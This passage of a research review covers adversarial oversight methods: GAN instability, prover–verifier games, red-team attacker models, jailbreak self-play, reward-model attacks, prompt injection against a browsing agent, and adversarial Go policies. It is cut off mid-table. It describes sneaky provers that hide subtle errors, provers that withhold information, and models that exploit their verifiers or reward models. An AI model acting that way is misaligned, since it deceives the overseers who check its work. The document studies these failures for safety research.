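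Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) uses a game with two numbers to show how competing players can fail to reach equilibrium. One player chooses *x* to make the product *xy* small, and the other chooses *y* to make it large. The equilibrium is at *x* = *y* = 0. If each player keeps moving in whichever direction helps at that moment, *x* changes at the rate −*y* and *y* at the rate *x*. If they start at *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, the second player raises *y* because *x* is positive. The first player then lowers *x* until it is negative, so the second player starts lowering *y*. The pair travels around a circle of radius 1 forever. If the players take separate steps of size 0.1, the circle becomes a spiral. After 100 steps they are about 1.64 from the equilibrium, further than they started, even though every move improves a player's position against the current opponent.

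GANs can cycle in a similar way. The generator makes one kind of sample until the discriminator learns to reject it, then switches to another. This is often a form of *mode collapse*, in which the generator produces only a few of the many kinds of sample in the data. The tutorial suggests that the order of play may be responsible. If the generator is fixed first, it has to match the whole dataset, since the discriminator will find whatever is missing or overproduced. If the discriminator is fixed first, the generator can put all its output on the one sample the discriminator rates highest. Training updates both at once, which is meant to approximate the first order but often gives results closer to the second.

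Mode collapse matters less when the goal is correct answers, because a proposer needs only one good answer to each question. Cycling is a bigger concern, because a verifier trained only on the latest exploits could lose its ability to reject earlier ones, and the proposer could then return to them.

A discriminator can also become too accurate to be useful for training a generator. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) trained generators for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data, froze them, and trained new discriminators from scratch. The discriminators distinguished real from generated images perfectly, sometimes after fewer than 50 steps, even when the generated images were remarkably good. They explain that real and generated images each occupy a thin slice of the space of possible images, and that two such slices almost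 never line up. A perfect discriminator can give a score of one everywhere on the real slice and zero everywhere on the generated slice. Small changes to a generated image then leave its score at zero, so the score provides no information about which changes would help. They prove that if a discriminator is within ε of this perfect one, the generator's gradient is smaller than a constant times ε/(1 − ε), so the gradient shrinks toward zero as the discriminator approaches perfection.

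The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* argues against limiting the discriminator, because the discriminator estimates the ratio of *p* to *q* correctly only when it is optimal. The tutorial instead recommends changing the generator's objective to maximizing log D(G(*z*)), which gives a strong gradient even when the discriminator easily rejects the generator's samples. But Arjovsky and Bottou report that even with this objective, the generator's updates get worse as the discriminator improves, and training becomes very unstable.

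### An adversarial critic for reasoning traces

An image generator can learn from tiny changes to its pixels, but a language model's words can't change by tiny amounts. Developers therefore have to pass the evaluator's verdicts back in another way, such as reinforcement learning. Wang (2026), in *TraceForge*, did this with pairs of better and worse outputs. Wang wanted to train a small model on a stronger model's answers when the stronger model's provider hides the reasoning behind them. The generator sees a conversation and its final answer, and writes a reasoning trace in the style of the Qwen family of models. A critic learns to tell these traces from real Qwen traces.

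Wang first used a critic smaller than the generator, and the critic learned shortcuts within a few hundred steps. It still scored well on pairs it hadn't seen, so the usual test of a classifier didn't reveal the problem, but the generator learned nothing from it. Wang fixed this by making the critic at least as large as the generator, but gives no figures for the original failure.

In each of five rounds, the generator then wrote 5,000 traces. Those that fooled the critic became training data for the critic, and those that didn't became training data for the generator. A separate model rated how likely each trace was to be genuine:

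| Traces | Average authenticity score |
|---|---|
| Generated, before adversarial training | 0.54 |
| Generated, after five rounds | 0.68 |
| Generated, critic's choice of the best of four | 0.82 |
| Genuine | 0.66 |

The generated traces scored as high as the genuine ones, as the theory predicts. After the critic selected among them, they scored well above the genuine ones, which should be impossible if the score measures authenticity. By then the rating model was probably rewarding something else, such as how typical of the family a trace looked.

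Wang notes that these scores don't measure whether the reasoning is correct, but there is some indirect evidence that the traces are useful. A student model trained on them scored 3.7 and 7.1 percentage points higher on two coding benchmarks than one trained on the stronger model's own traces. The 3.7-point difference is hard to interpret because Wang ran each comparison once, and the second student's score on that benchmark fell from 66 to 34 during training before recovering to 65. The 7.1-point lead held at every checkpoint.

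### Why the order of play matters

A prover–verifier game replaces the labels "real" and "generated" with "correct" and "incorrect". Anil and colleagues studied a version with yes/no questions. The verifier earns its reward by answering correctly, and the prover earns its reward whenever the verifier says yes. The players therefore cooperate when the true answer is yes and compete when it is no.

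A player moves by fixing its strategy, which in practice means the weights of its network. Anil and colleagues considered all eight ways to order the prover's move, the verifier's move and the arrival of the problem:

| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| Verifier moves before both the prover and the problem (two orders) | Every equilibrium is a valid proof system |
| Prover and verifier move together, then the problem arrives | A valid proof system is an equilibrium, but so are some useless outcomes |
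| Prover, verifier, problem | The prover makes its messages uninformative |
| Problem arrives before the verifier moves (four orders) | The verifier needs no proof |

In the last case, the verifier can always say "yes" or always say "no", whichever suits the given problem, so it can answer correctly without learning anything about checking proofs.

Anil and colleagues call the uninformative case "flood the zone", after a disinformation strategy. Suppose half the true answers are yes, and the prover's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the verifier assigns to yes. If the prover commits to informative messages, the verifier learns to use them, and might assign yes a probability of 0.99 when it is true and 0.01 when it is false. The prover's average loss is then about 2.3. If the messages carry no information, the verifier can do no better than assign 0.5 every time, which lowers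 the prover's loss to about 0.7 and so gives it an incentive to withhold information.

A verifier that commits to its strategy first can remove this option by accepting only claims that come with a checkable proof. If the prover offers no proof, the verifier answers no, so the prover's best response is to supply a proof whenever one exists. No proof exists when the true answer is no.

Gradient training doesn't make either network commit before the other. Anil and colleagues updated the two in turn, then tested the verifier by freezing it and continuing to train the prover. This test matters because a verifier can look accurate just by noticing a habit in the prover's messages that happens to accompany false claims, and a prover that keeps learning can drop the habit.

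One of their tasks used 10 × 10 images containing a small plus sign, whose colour determined the answer. The verifier could see only part of the image, and the prover told it where to look. When the researchers froze the verifier and trained the prover further, all of the verifier's yes answers were correct. When they optimized the messages directly to fool it, 99% were correct. A verifier trained with a cooperative prover recognized true claims just as well, but under attack none of its yes answers were correct, because its training had included no false proofs and it had not learned to reject them.

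### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to written solutions of grade-school mathematics problems, using models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. In their main experiments the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. The prover was a single model that received one of two instructions. In its helpful role it earned reward for solutions that were correct and convinced the verifier, and in its sneaky role for solutions that were incorrect and convinced the verifier. Each round had three steps:

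1. The verifier starts from its original weights and learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using the known answers.
2. The prover also starts from its original weights and trains in both roles against the new verifier.
3. The prover's solutions join the data on which the next verifier will train, alongside solutions from the original model and all earlier rounds.

Only the verifier's training data changes between rounds. The old exploits stay in that data, so a later verifier should still detect them, which is one defence against cycling.

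Within each round, correct and sneaky solutions both became more convincing, until the sneaky ones scored as well as the correct ones. The sneaky solutions took longer to catch up in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues also attacked the verifiers with separately trained sneaky provers. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, these attacks found no exploit within 8,000 training steps in any round after the initial one. A verifier ten times smaller remained exploitable until round 4.

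The sneaky solutions also became subtler. A solution from early in round 1 discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and whether relatives had pressured the seller, and the verifier still gave it a high score. A solution from round 3 worked out how two people should split the cost of paint. Every step was reasonable except one, which gave 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. That error raised the amount of paint from three gallons to four and each person's share from $75 to $100.

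Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution and collected almost 16,000 judgments. The contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as the rounds progressed. In an earlier pilot, people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, which would suggest that the small verifier's weaknesses resemble human ones. But the pilot had only ten participants, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

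The verifier's size affected the results. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, and the provers produced repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they can't rule out poor tuning.

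Both experiments ran into the same difficulty, even though this result seems to contradict Wang's finding that a small critic fails. Kirchner and colleagues trained a tiny classifier to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. By the end of the first round it could do so almost perfectly, presumably from superficial features, but by the last round it did little better than chance. When they tried a reward that depended more on whether a solution was correct or incorrect, as its role required, than on how convincing it was, the two styles stayed easy to tell apart and the verifiers didn't improve consistently. They think a verifier in this situation learns to recognize who wrote a solution instead of whether it is right. A small evaluator may therefore be adequate only when right and wrong answers look alike on the surface.

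The most direct test of turning exploits into training data dropped the two roles. The prover maximized the verifier's score until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, and a mixture of its correct and incorrect solutions then went into the next verifier's training data. In later rounds the prover generally needed more steps to reach this point, so the verifier had become harder to fool in the same way. The evidence for more general improvement was much weaker, because the verifiers became more robust to the other attacks only some of the time, and in the pilot the solutions became no easier for people to judge.

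### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover for correctness alone. It began to solve each problem in several ways and eventually wrote largely unintelligible solutions that still reached the right answer. Contractors became slower and less accurate at judging them. The helpful prover's solutions remained about as easy to check as the original model's. It solved many more problems than the original model, but fewer than the prover trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60%, against 80% for the prover trained for correctness alone.

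A high tax would give developers a reason to skip the training. Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding it by letting one model solve the problem by any method and having another write a checkable proof. They also saw a safety benefit, since training a model to make its working look convincing might teach it to hide its intentions.

Kim and Lee trained a verifier against an adversary. They first trained a solver for correctness and froze it. A translator then rewrote each solution for the verifier while keeping the solver's answer. A sneaky translator argued for wrong answers, and was shown the right answer so that it could avoid giving it. They prove that, if the verifier commits first, a translator at equilibrium always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound.

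| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappears, as expected when the translator keeps the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. It is less clear whether the translations are easier to check. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and the faithful translator's proofs generally became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee ran no test with people. The ordinary game may also look worse than it should, because its prover could not reason before writing its proof.

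When the solver's answer is wrong, a translator that keeps the answer and is rewarded for persuasion would learn to defend the error. Kim and Lee therefore reverse the reward in those cases, penalizing proofs that the verifier rates as unusually convincing. This requires knowing when the solver is wrong. Because the translator writes its proof separately, a good proof shows that the answer is right but not how the solver reached it.

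### Letting the verifier ask questions

In all these games the prover sends a finished argument and the verifier can't reply, which Hammond and Adam-Day show is a serious limit. Anil and colleagues proved that equilibria match valid proofs, but only under restrictions such as a prover that never randomizes. Hammond and Adam-Day construct a problem where, without these restrictions, an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof. Their protocol, the *neural interactive proof*, restores the match by letting the verifier and prover exchange messages over many rounds.

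Questions help because the prover can't predict them. Suppose a prover claims that two networks of dots and lines have the same shape. The verifier picks a random dot in one network and asks for its counterpart in the other. A prover that keeps giving plausible answers has probably found a real match. In an experiment with small networks, verifiers that could ask questions learned to classify the valid cases almost perfectly, while the other protocols brought no improvement. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task, which suits questioning unusually well.

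In theory, questioning one prover over many rounds lets an efficient verifier check everything in PSPACE, as debate does with two opponents. Adding a second prover extends this to the class NEXP. Both provers may want to deceive the verifier, and they may agree on a story beforehand. But they can't communicate during questioning, so the verifier can compare their answers, like a detective interviewing two suspects in separate rooms.

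Ordinary training minimizes the verifier's average error, which can leave a few inputs on which a prover always succeeds. Hammond and Adam-Day's theory instead minimizes the error on the worst input. One way to do this is to add another adversary that chooses the problems on which the verifier does badly. Their experiments didn't include this adversary.

Hammond and Adam-Day also tested the protocols on Python programs, half of which contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. GPT-4o acted as prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as verifier. Every protocol was somewhat more accurate than a verifier trained alone, and the neural interactive proofs gained the most, about 11%. Part of this gain may come from how the lone verifier was trained. Training kept only the cases the verifier had judged correctly, so a verifier that already rejected too many programs learned to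 reject even more. When they replaced some of its verdicts with the true labels, the lone verifier's accuracy rose greatly. The interactive protocols' average accuracy changed little, though every protocol became less likely to fail repeatedly on the same program.

### Where the labels come from

All these verifiers learned from an answer key: the colour of a plus sign, the solution to a school problem, or the result of running a program's tests. The tasks that most need adversarial oversight have no answer key. An exploit can improve the evaluator only if someone recognizes it.

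Suppose a prover finds 100 kinds of exploit and human labelers recognize 90 of them. The other ten enter the training data labeled as correct. The next verifier rejects the 90 and accepts the ten with more confidence than before, so the prover has an incentive to concentrate on those ten. The labelers then see mostly the kinds of exploit they miss. Each round still removes some of the verifier's errors, but it also trains the verifier to repeat the labelers' mistakes, which wouldn't happen if the labels came from an answer key.

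Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs known answers and suggest that a verifier trained on many tasks with answer keys might also work on tasks without them. They used a single dataset, so they didn't test this. They also mention training on signals that need no labels, such as whether a model's answers agree with one another or convince a judge. But a model can be consistently wrong, and convincingness was the proxy that needed correcting.

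Developers can also create labels by planting errors in sound work, as Hammond and Adam-Day did with their bugs. They then know the result is flawed, even if a reader would never notice. This method still requires work known to be sound. It also trains the verifier on the flaws someone thought to plant, which may differ from those a prover under optimization pressure would find.

Another possibility is to replace labels with checks that have a known chance of catching an error. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person who questions a model about one claim and accepts it after enough checks have passed. If each check has a known maximum chance of passing a false claim, the checks together can limit the overall chance of accepting one, whatever the model says and without labeled examples. The analysis also allows for mistakes by the person.

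How well this works depends on how likely each check is to catch an error. One classic test of a matrix multiplication uses a random list of zeros and ones, and a wrong product passes at most half the time. The chance that a wrong product passes five independent tests is at most about 3%. But if a conference schedule violates one of its 20 requirements, checking one requirement at random finds the violation only one time in 20. A reviewer would need 59 such checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, and could instead check all 20 requirements once.

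Extra checks also make it more likely that a true claim will be rejected. If a reviewer carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, and any mistake makes a true claim fail, that claim passes five checks about 90% of the time but 59 checks only about 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues leave the rate at which checks catch errors to be established separately for each application. This can be done for matrix products and schedules, but nobody knows how to do it for the claim that a research plan is sound.

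## The case for red-team models

Instead of planting known flaws, developers can train a red-team model to find ones that nobody has thought of. It learns to make another model, the target, fail, usually in a loop:

1. The red-team model, or attacker, writes test inputs.
2. The target responds.
3. A classifier, or another kind of judge, decides which responses are failures.
4. The attacker earns reward for each failure and learns to cause more of them.
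5. Developers repair the target, often by training it to respond better to the same inputs, and start again.

A red-team model is a kind of critic, but it chooses the questions itself instead of criticizing answers to someone else's questions. Unlike a critic in a debate, which can beat a sound answer by bluffing, it has to produce an input on which the target actually misbehaves. A person can often confirm the misbehavior by reading a single exchange. The search also happens before deployment, when a failure uses computing time but harms no users.

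### Half a million questions for a chatbot

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used this approach on a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters. To attack it, they prompted the chatbot's underlying language model to continue a list of questions to ask someone, and it wrote 500,000 questions. A smaller model trained to recognize offensive text flagged the chatbot's replies to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%.

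Training the attacker further with reinforcement learning, using the classifier's score as the reward, raised the rate of offensive replies to over 40%. But 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because training had reinforced asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, a question that often worked. This resembles mode collapse in a GAN, and it makes the results less useful, since developers learn less from 200,000 versions of one failure than from 18,444 varied failures.

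Perez and colleagues limited the problem by penalizing the attacker for drifting too far from the original language model. With a stronger penalty, its questions were about as varied, and about as likely to provoke an offensive reply, as those written by paid human adversaries. But 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from the attackers trained by reinforcement learning and 2.3% of those from the original model. Perez and colleagues concluded that human and automated search complement each other.

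### Training attacker and defender together

When the target is fixed, nothing in training pushes an attacker model to change an attack that works. Several groups have therefore trained attacker and target together, mostly on *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues' *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains a single model to play both attacker and defender. As attacker, it rewrites plain requests, half of them harmful and half harmless. It tries to make the harmful ones look innocent and the harmless ones look suspicious. As defender, it earns reward for refusing the harmful requests and answering the harmless ones, so it can't win by refusing everything. A separate classifier decides which role wins.

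Training the defender alongside the attacker made the attacks more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. When the defender was learning too, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

Liu and colleagues also prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero and that unsafe responses score below zero. A defender can guarantee itself zero by always refusing, so its average score at equilibrium can't be negative. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would gain by sending that prompt every time, so the players would not be at equilibrium. "Safe" here means safe according to the scoring model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

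In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) disagree with two parts of this design. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks is unsafe to deploy as a defender, so they train two separate models. They also reject the zero-sum reward because it lets the attacker win by making the defender produce gibberish. In their game, the attacker wins on a harmful request only if the defender complies, and on a harmless one only if the defender avoids answering. The attacker therefore has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

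On HarmBench, a standard set of jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 31.6% of the time against the original Qwen2.5-7B model, 16.8% against a version trained with Liu and colleagues' method, and 4.7% against one trained with Paulus and colleagues' method. Some models also answered fewer harmless prompts that looked suspicious. A Llama model trained in the same way answered 69.9% of such prompts on another benchmark, down from 98.8%.

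### Moving attacks and fixed attacks

Three experiments compared a learning attacker with a fixed alternative and measured how often harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset succeeded against the defender after training. The third is from Wen, He and colleagues' *MAGIC* (2026), which alternates between training two separate models.

| Experiment | What stayed fixed | Attack success after training on fixed attacks | Attack success after training on moving attacks |
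|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | A set of prompts | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Paulus and colleagues | An attacker trained only to use the right format | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| Wen and colleagues | An attacker trained on 20 known strategies | 12.7% | 19.8% |

The rows aren't comparable because the models and judges differ. Within each row, moving attacks did better in the first two experiments and worse in the third. But Wen and colleagues' fixed attacker produced a defender that refused too much. On a separate test, it answered 81.2% of harmless prompts, against 94.5% for the defender that faced a learning attacker, and it was also worse at following ordinary instructions. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without the share of harmless prompts answered. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the two defenders answered almost the same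 share (96.9% and 96.3%), so the gain probably didn't come from extra refusals.

Attacks that adapt to the defender therefore seem better overall, although the advantage depends on how good the fixed attacks are. Some of the advantage may also come from variety. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained two defenders the same way, changing only the source of the attacks. One defender trained on prompts from an attacker that had learned by reinforcement learning, without seeing any example jailbreaks. The other trained on prompts from a single existing method, PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt until it works. Across five attack methods, a score for how harmful the responses were fell by 43.2% for the first defender and 28.6% for the second. Both defenders trained on attacks collected in advance, so adaptation can't explain the difference. Adaptation did help later,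 when three rounds of retraining the attacker and defender brought the reduction to 76%.

The first defender had also learned to refuse fictional prompts too broadly, because the attacker had relied heavily on fictional framings. It refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests, but it answered only 44.4% of 250 safe prompts chosen to resemble unsafe ones, and only 8% of those set in games or fiction.

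### Attacks on reward models

Red-teaming can also improve the judge. A *reward model* is a judge trained on human preferences to score answers, and developers use its scores to train other models. The attacker looks for bad answers that the reward model overrates, but it is hard to know that an answer is bad without an answer key.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker to write answers that one reward model, the target, scores high and a second reward model scores low. An answer must first score higher with the target than a typical answer. The attacker then earns R<sub>1</sub> − λR<sub>2</sub>, where R<sub>1</sub> is the target's score, R<sub>2</sub> is the second model's score, and λ is a weight of about 10. Both scores are measured in standard deviations from the average. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1 with the target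 and −2 with the second model earns the attacker 1 + 20 = 21.

This attack succeeded against three leading reward models. Human evaluators agreed that the model had given the worse of two answers the higher score in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. One model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the question, another did not penalize gibberish in the middle of a long answer, and the third overrated text with no punctuation.

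Bukharin and colleagues repaired a reward model by adding about 1,000 pairs of answers to its training data and retraining it from scratch. In each pair, an ordinary answer was marked as better than one of the attacker's. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Language models trained on the repaired model's scores kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as usual. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

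On a standard test of reward models, the repaired model scored 84.0%, barely above a conventional model's 83.3%. This kind of test contains few answers like the attacker's, so it couldn't have measured most of the benefit.

### What the search doesn't reach

The main objection to red-teaming is that an attacker finds only the failures its own search can reach (the *coverage problem*). For example, when Wen and colleagues trained a defender, the success rate of one set of single-prompt jailbreaks fell from 36.5% to 2.3%. They then tested the same defender against an attacker that could hold a conversation and try ten strategies for each harmful request. At least one strategy worked for 85.4% of requests, compared with 94.9% before training. The second test is much harsher, and training on single prompts had done little to prepare the defender for it. Wen and colleagues say that their attacker's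 exploration depends heavily on its initial training data and capability.

Paulus and colleagues limited their attacker to readable text because, they argued, a separate filter can catch unreadable attacks. Readable prompts from PAIR fooled their defender 7.2% of the time, compared with 37.2% for Liu and colleagues' defender. A method that adds meaningless strings of characters fooled the two defenders at similar rates, 25.3% and 23.4% respectively.

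Reward models can also give high scores to gibberish. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), a fixed random permutation scrambles the attacker's answers before the reward model scores them. The share of scrambled answers that scored higher than reference answers written by GPT-5 rose from 1.1% at the start of training to 100% by the end. An attacker that wrote only fluent text would not have found these exploits.

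More attacks don't necessarily mean better coverage. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) found that attackers tended to switch from topics where they rarely succeeded to easier ones. A large collection of successful attacks may therefore contain the same attack many times. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more prompt injections of one type left AI agents easier to hijack. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads while working, such as an email. Bukharin and colleagues also found that adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse for reward models, and they suspect the examples were too similar.

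For the same reason, a search that finds nothing proves little. Suppose a target passes all of 500,000 randomly chosen tests. If its failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)<sup>500,000</sup>, which drops to 5% when *p* is about six in a million. We can be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than that, but a service that handled a billion similar inputs could still fail about 6,000 times. This limit also holds only for inputs like those tested, and human adversaries can use any input they like. A trained attacker's inputs aren't a random sample, so its lack of success doesn't put a limit on the failure rate.

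### Errors in deciding what counts as a failure

The classifier that scores the responses is another proxy. In one example from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), a chatbot politely explained that cats can't be friends with humans, and the classifier gave the reply a 98.7% probability of being toxic. A few false alarms do little harm in a random search. But an attacker trained on the classifier's scores is rewarded equally for false alarms and real failures, so it may learn to produce false alarms if they are easier.

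Attackers can also cheat by rewriting a harmful request into a harmless one. The target will answer it, and a careless scoring rule will count the answer as a successful jailbreak. Markasserithodi and colleagues deal with this by multiplying two scores, one for getting past the target's refusal and one for whether the response still serves the original request. A rewrite that scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second gets a combined score of 0. If the scores were added, it would get the same combined score as a rewrite that scored 0.5 on both.

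Missed failures are harder to deal with because nobody sees them. The attacker gets no reward for a failure that the classifier misses, so training steers it away from such failures. Bukharin and colleagues' formula has an extreme version of this effect. If both reward models give a bad answer a score of 2, the attacker's reward is 2 − 20 = −18, so it learns to avoid the errors that the two models share. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss these errors. Perez and colleagues suggest flagging more borderline replies, which would catch more failures but also cause more false alarms.

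How the judge evaluates responses can matter more than whether the attacker learns. Paulus and colleagues' judge normally compares two responses and picks the better one. When it scored each response separately, the success rate of attacks on the trained defender rose from 8.5% to 30.8%, a bigger change than they got by preventing the attacker from learning. They think separate scores are easier to exploit.

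Liu and colleagues reply that their gains don't come from one classifier's mistakes. They trained one defender with the WildGuard classifier and a second with a different classifier, then had WildGuard evaluate both. If the first defender had mainly learned to exploit WildGuard, it should have scored better than the second. Instead, attacks succeeded against it 17.9% of the time, compared with 15.6% for the second defender and 30.3% for the original model. This is good evidence against an exploit specific to WildGuard, but the test couldn't detect an error that both classifiers make.

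### Diversity rewards and independent attackers

One of several answers to the coverage problem is to reward the attacker for novelty as well as success, so that a second question about invisibility earns less than the first. Curiosity-driven red-teaming takes this approach, and *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has the same aim. The designer still has to choose a measure of novelty, and an attacker may satisfy it with superficial changes in wording.

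Another answer is to use several attackers. If one misses 20% of failures and a second, independent attacker also misses 20%, together they miss only 4%. If the second is a copy of the first, they could still miss nearly 20%. Adding people or differently trained models therefore helps more than adding copies. The security company Gray Swan is recruiting people on a large scale, with $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

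Developers can also give their own red-team models advantages that outside attackers lack. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to hijack the company's web-browsing agent. Before committing to an attack, the model can try it in a simulator and read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to users. It found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. In one case, a planted email caused the agent to send the user's resignation when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

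By July 2026, OpenAI's latest models had reached the ceiling on commonly used robustness tests, so those tests could no longer guide improvements. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a stronger attacker trained through self-play. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that OpenAI judged the attacker too effective to release but used it to harden GPT-5.6. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be fully solved, and that its goal is to find attacks before outsiders do and make new ones more expensive.

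## The case that competition only moves the exploit

A company defending its model can do well by finding most attacks before outsiders do. Sceptics argue that oversight during training is harder because the attacker is the model being trained, which can try its answers on the evaluator millions of times. Adding a critic or a trained verifier may stop some exploits, but these are also neural networks, and their errors give the model something new to exploit.

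### The vulnerable helper

The research nonprofit FAR.AI made this argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It calls the model that developers want to deploy the *main system*, and any model that helps them train or check it a *helper*. Most proposals for aligning AI rely on helpers. If a helper's output determines the main system's reward, training favours main-system behaviour that exploits the helper.

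The argument also requires helpers to remain exploitable. FAR.AI knew of no machine learning system with a nontrivial task that had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. Researchers had spent almost a decade trying to protect image classifiers from small changes to pixels. On a standard test, one of the best defences guaranteed the right label for 77.8% of images if the changes were very slight. If the changes were three times as large, but still invisible to people, it guaranteed the right label for only 54.6%, less than the 62% that AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, got right on unaltered images. FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that the problem would be solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved.

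It then rated several approaches by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper:

| Approach | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, including debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, amplified by letting the model consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
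| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

These ratings are subjective. The main system's ability to fool the helper depends on its computing power and on how much it can find out about the helper. Its incentive to do so is highest when the helper supplies the training signal, as in the first two rows. A model that only imitates demonstrations has little incentive to fool a helper, but it can't get much better than the demonstrators.

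*Scalable oversight* covers methods that use AI to help people supervise work they couldn't judge alone. FAR.AI accepts that these methods are designed to stop a model from tricking people, but objects that they don't protect against an output that fools both the person and the AI helping them.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The board game Go should be a good test of whether competition makes systems robust. The game is zero-sum, the rules decide the winner without error, and the best programs became far stronger than any human through self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

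The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. It started with random weights and trained by playing frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions and moving to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough. It chose moves by searching ahead, using KataGo's own network to predict the replies. It could run that network on any position but couldn't read the weights.

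The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go, then passed too and won. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early, which defeated this adversary completely. They trained a second adversary against the patched program.

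The second adversary found a different exploit. It gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures the group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of games against a KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. With ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a fast home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

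The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. People can also learn its exploit. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. *Human games*, the project's collection of game records, lists 14 successful attacks in 15 games against a leading KataGo bot on a public server, and six wins in nine games against another strong program, Leela Zero. Pelrine even won after giving the KataGo bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

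### What later defences achieved

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning against versions that searched even a little. But after further training against the defended program, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games in which KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

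Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence, along with two other defences. One was an arms race in which an adversary and KataGo took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which mainly detects local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined both kinds of network in one program. The table gives the attackers' win rates and, where it affects the comparison, the number of positions the defender searched per move.

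| Defence | Attacks from before the defence | Attacks trained against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | 0% | 65% (4,096) |
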